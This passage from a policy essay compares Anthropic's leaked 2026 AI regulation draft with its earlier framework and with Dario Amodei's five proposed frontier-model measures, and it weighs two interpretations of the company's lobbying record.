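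The June framework also used the word "imminent", but as a reason to let the government act faster, whereas the September draft made imminent danger the condition for blocking a model at all. One of the framework's options, like the draft, required the agency to sue before it could impose any remedy. If a catastrophe was imminent, however, temporary measures could take effect first and would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them, which is close to what Mowshowitz wanted.

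The framework warned that companies might look for whichever evaluator would "ask the least of them", which later became the critics' main complaint about evaluators. It suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but the draft contained neither safeguard.

The preemption clause matched the framework more closely than Amodei's later apology suggests. It took from the states roughly the subjects that the framework would have let Congress take over, and like the framework, it resolved doubts in the states' favour. Its main failing was that the federal system offered in exchange fell well short of the one in the framework. It also barred states from suspending a dangerous model.

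Anthropic has a partial defence. The framework was tentative about enforcement, saying policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model". It suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and presented its limits on the agency's power as options to mix and match. Someone could choose the lightest option on each point and believe in good faith that the result was a translation of the framework. But Anthropic makes preemption conditional on the framework's strongest measures, so it can't reasonably offer Congress preemption with the weakest ones.

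### The five measures promised in December

In his December post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support five measures from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on 30 November 2026. The first *We Must Pace the Frontier* is the September essay, which Cimino cited in October in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposals in detail:

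1. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
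5. The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under the second measure, the government would license the evaluators, which would correct one of the draft's main faults. In the essay, Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as releases, whenever they pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". That wording includes no casualty figure and does not require the danger to be imminent. He still wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

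The waiting period is the newest idea. If a company finished a model on 1 March, its researchers couldn't use it to build the next one until 30 April, or 30 May under the longer rule. Other safety work could continue meanwhile. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while governments negotiate an international agreement.

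Anthropic has begun to apply a milder version to itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would try a 14-day wait after each model that advances the frontier, and that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These are the first steps Anthropic has announced towards slowing down without waiting for others, but they are small. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

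Nobody has published bill text for the five measures. Amodei offered the essay only as an outline, and Anthropic may not write its own bill. According to Mowshowitz's list, the existing bills that the essay supports are meant to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China.

The politics are also uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review, said Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". If that is right, Anthropic will soon have to choose, as it did in 2024, between holding out for a strong bill and supporting a weaker one that might pass.

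### Two readings of the record

Amodei describes a company that asks for the strongest law it thinks is politically possible. SB 53 is the best evidence for this, because a compromise became law and made stricter state bills easier to pass. The campaign against the freeze and the support for Wiener also fit his description. Anthropic's public proposals fit it too, since they moved from liability after a disaster, in 2024, to a power to block training, in 2026.

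The less favourable reading is that Anthropic supports regulation in general but weakens specific provisions, which tend to be those governing when the government can step in. In 2024 it asked California not to enforce precautions before harm occurred, and in 2025 it wanted companies to have a chance to correct violations before New York acted. The 2026 draft allowed a blocking order only when a disaster was imminent. Hashim thinks the draft shows that business interests prevailed over safety.

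That pattern has an innocent explanation, since someone who distrusts officials and thinks the science is immature would make the same requests. Amodei has expressed both concerns for years, so he didn't invent them after the leak. But the conflict of interest remains, because the requests also spare Anthropic the kind of enforcement that would hurt it most.

Amodei's reading is mostly convincing for the bills of 2024 and 2025, with the RAISE Act as the main exception, but it isn't convincing for the leaked draft. The FRONTIER Act already had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and it was stronger than the draft on evaluators and emergency powers. Anthropic could have argued that only a weaker bill would pass. But Amodei wrote that the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a law, so he can't also defend its weak clauses as compromises needed to pass one.

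The two readings imply different behaviour by Anthropic on the next strong bill. Wiener, who takes his seat in January, wants testing, a regulator and a kill switch, which would make such a bill difficult for the industry to accept. Anthropic will probably endorse the bill's aims, so the amendments it asks for in private will be better evidence of which reading is right, particularly if they concern what the government may do before anyone is hurt.
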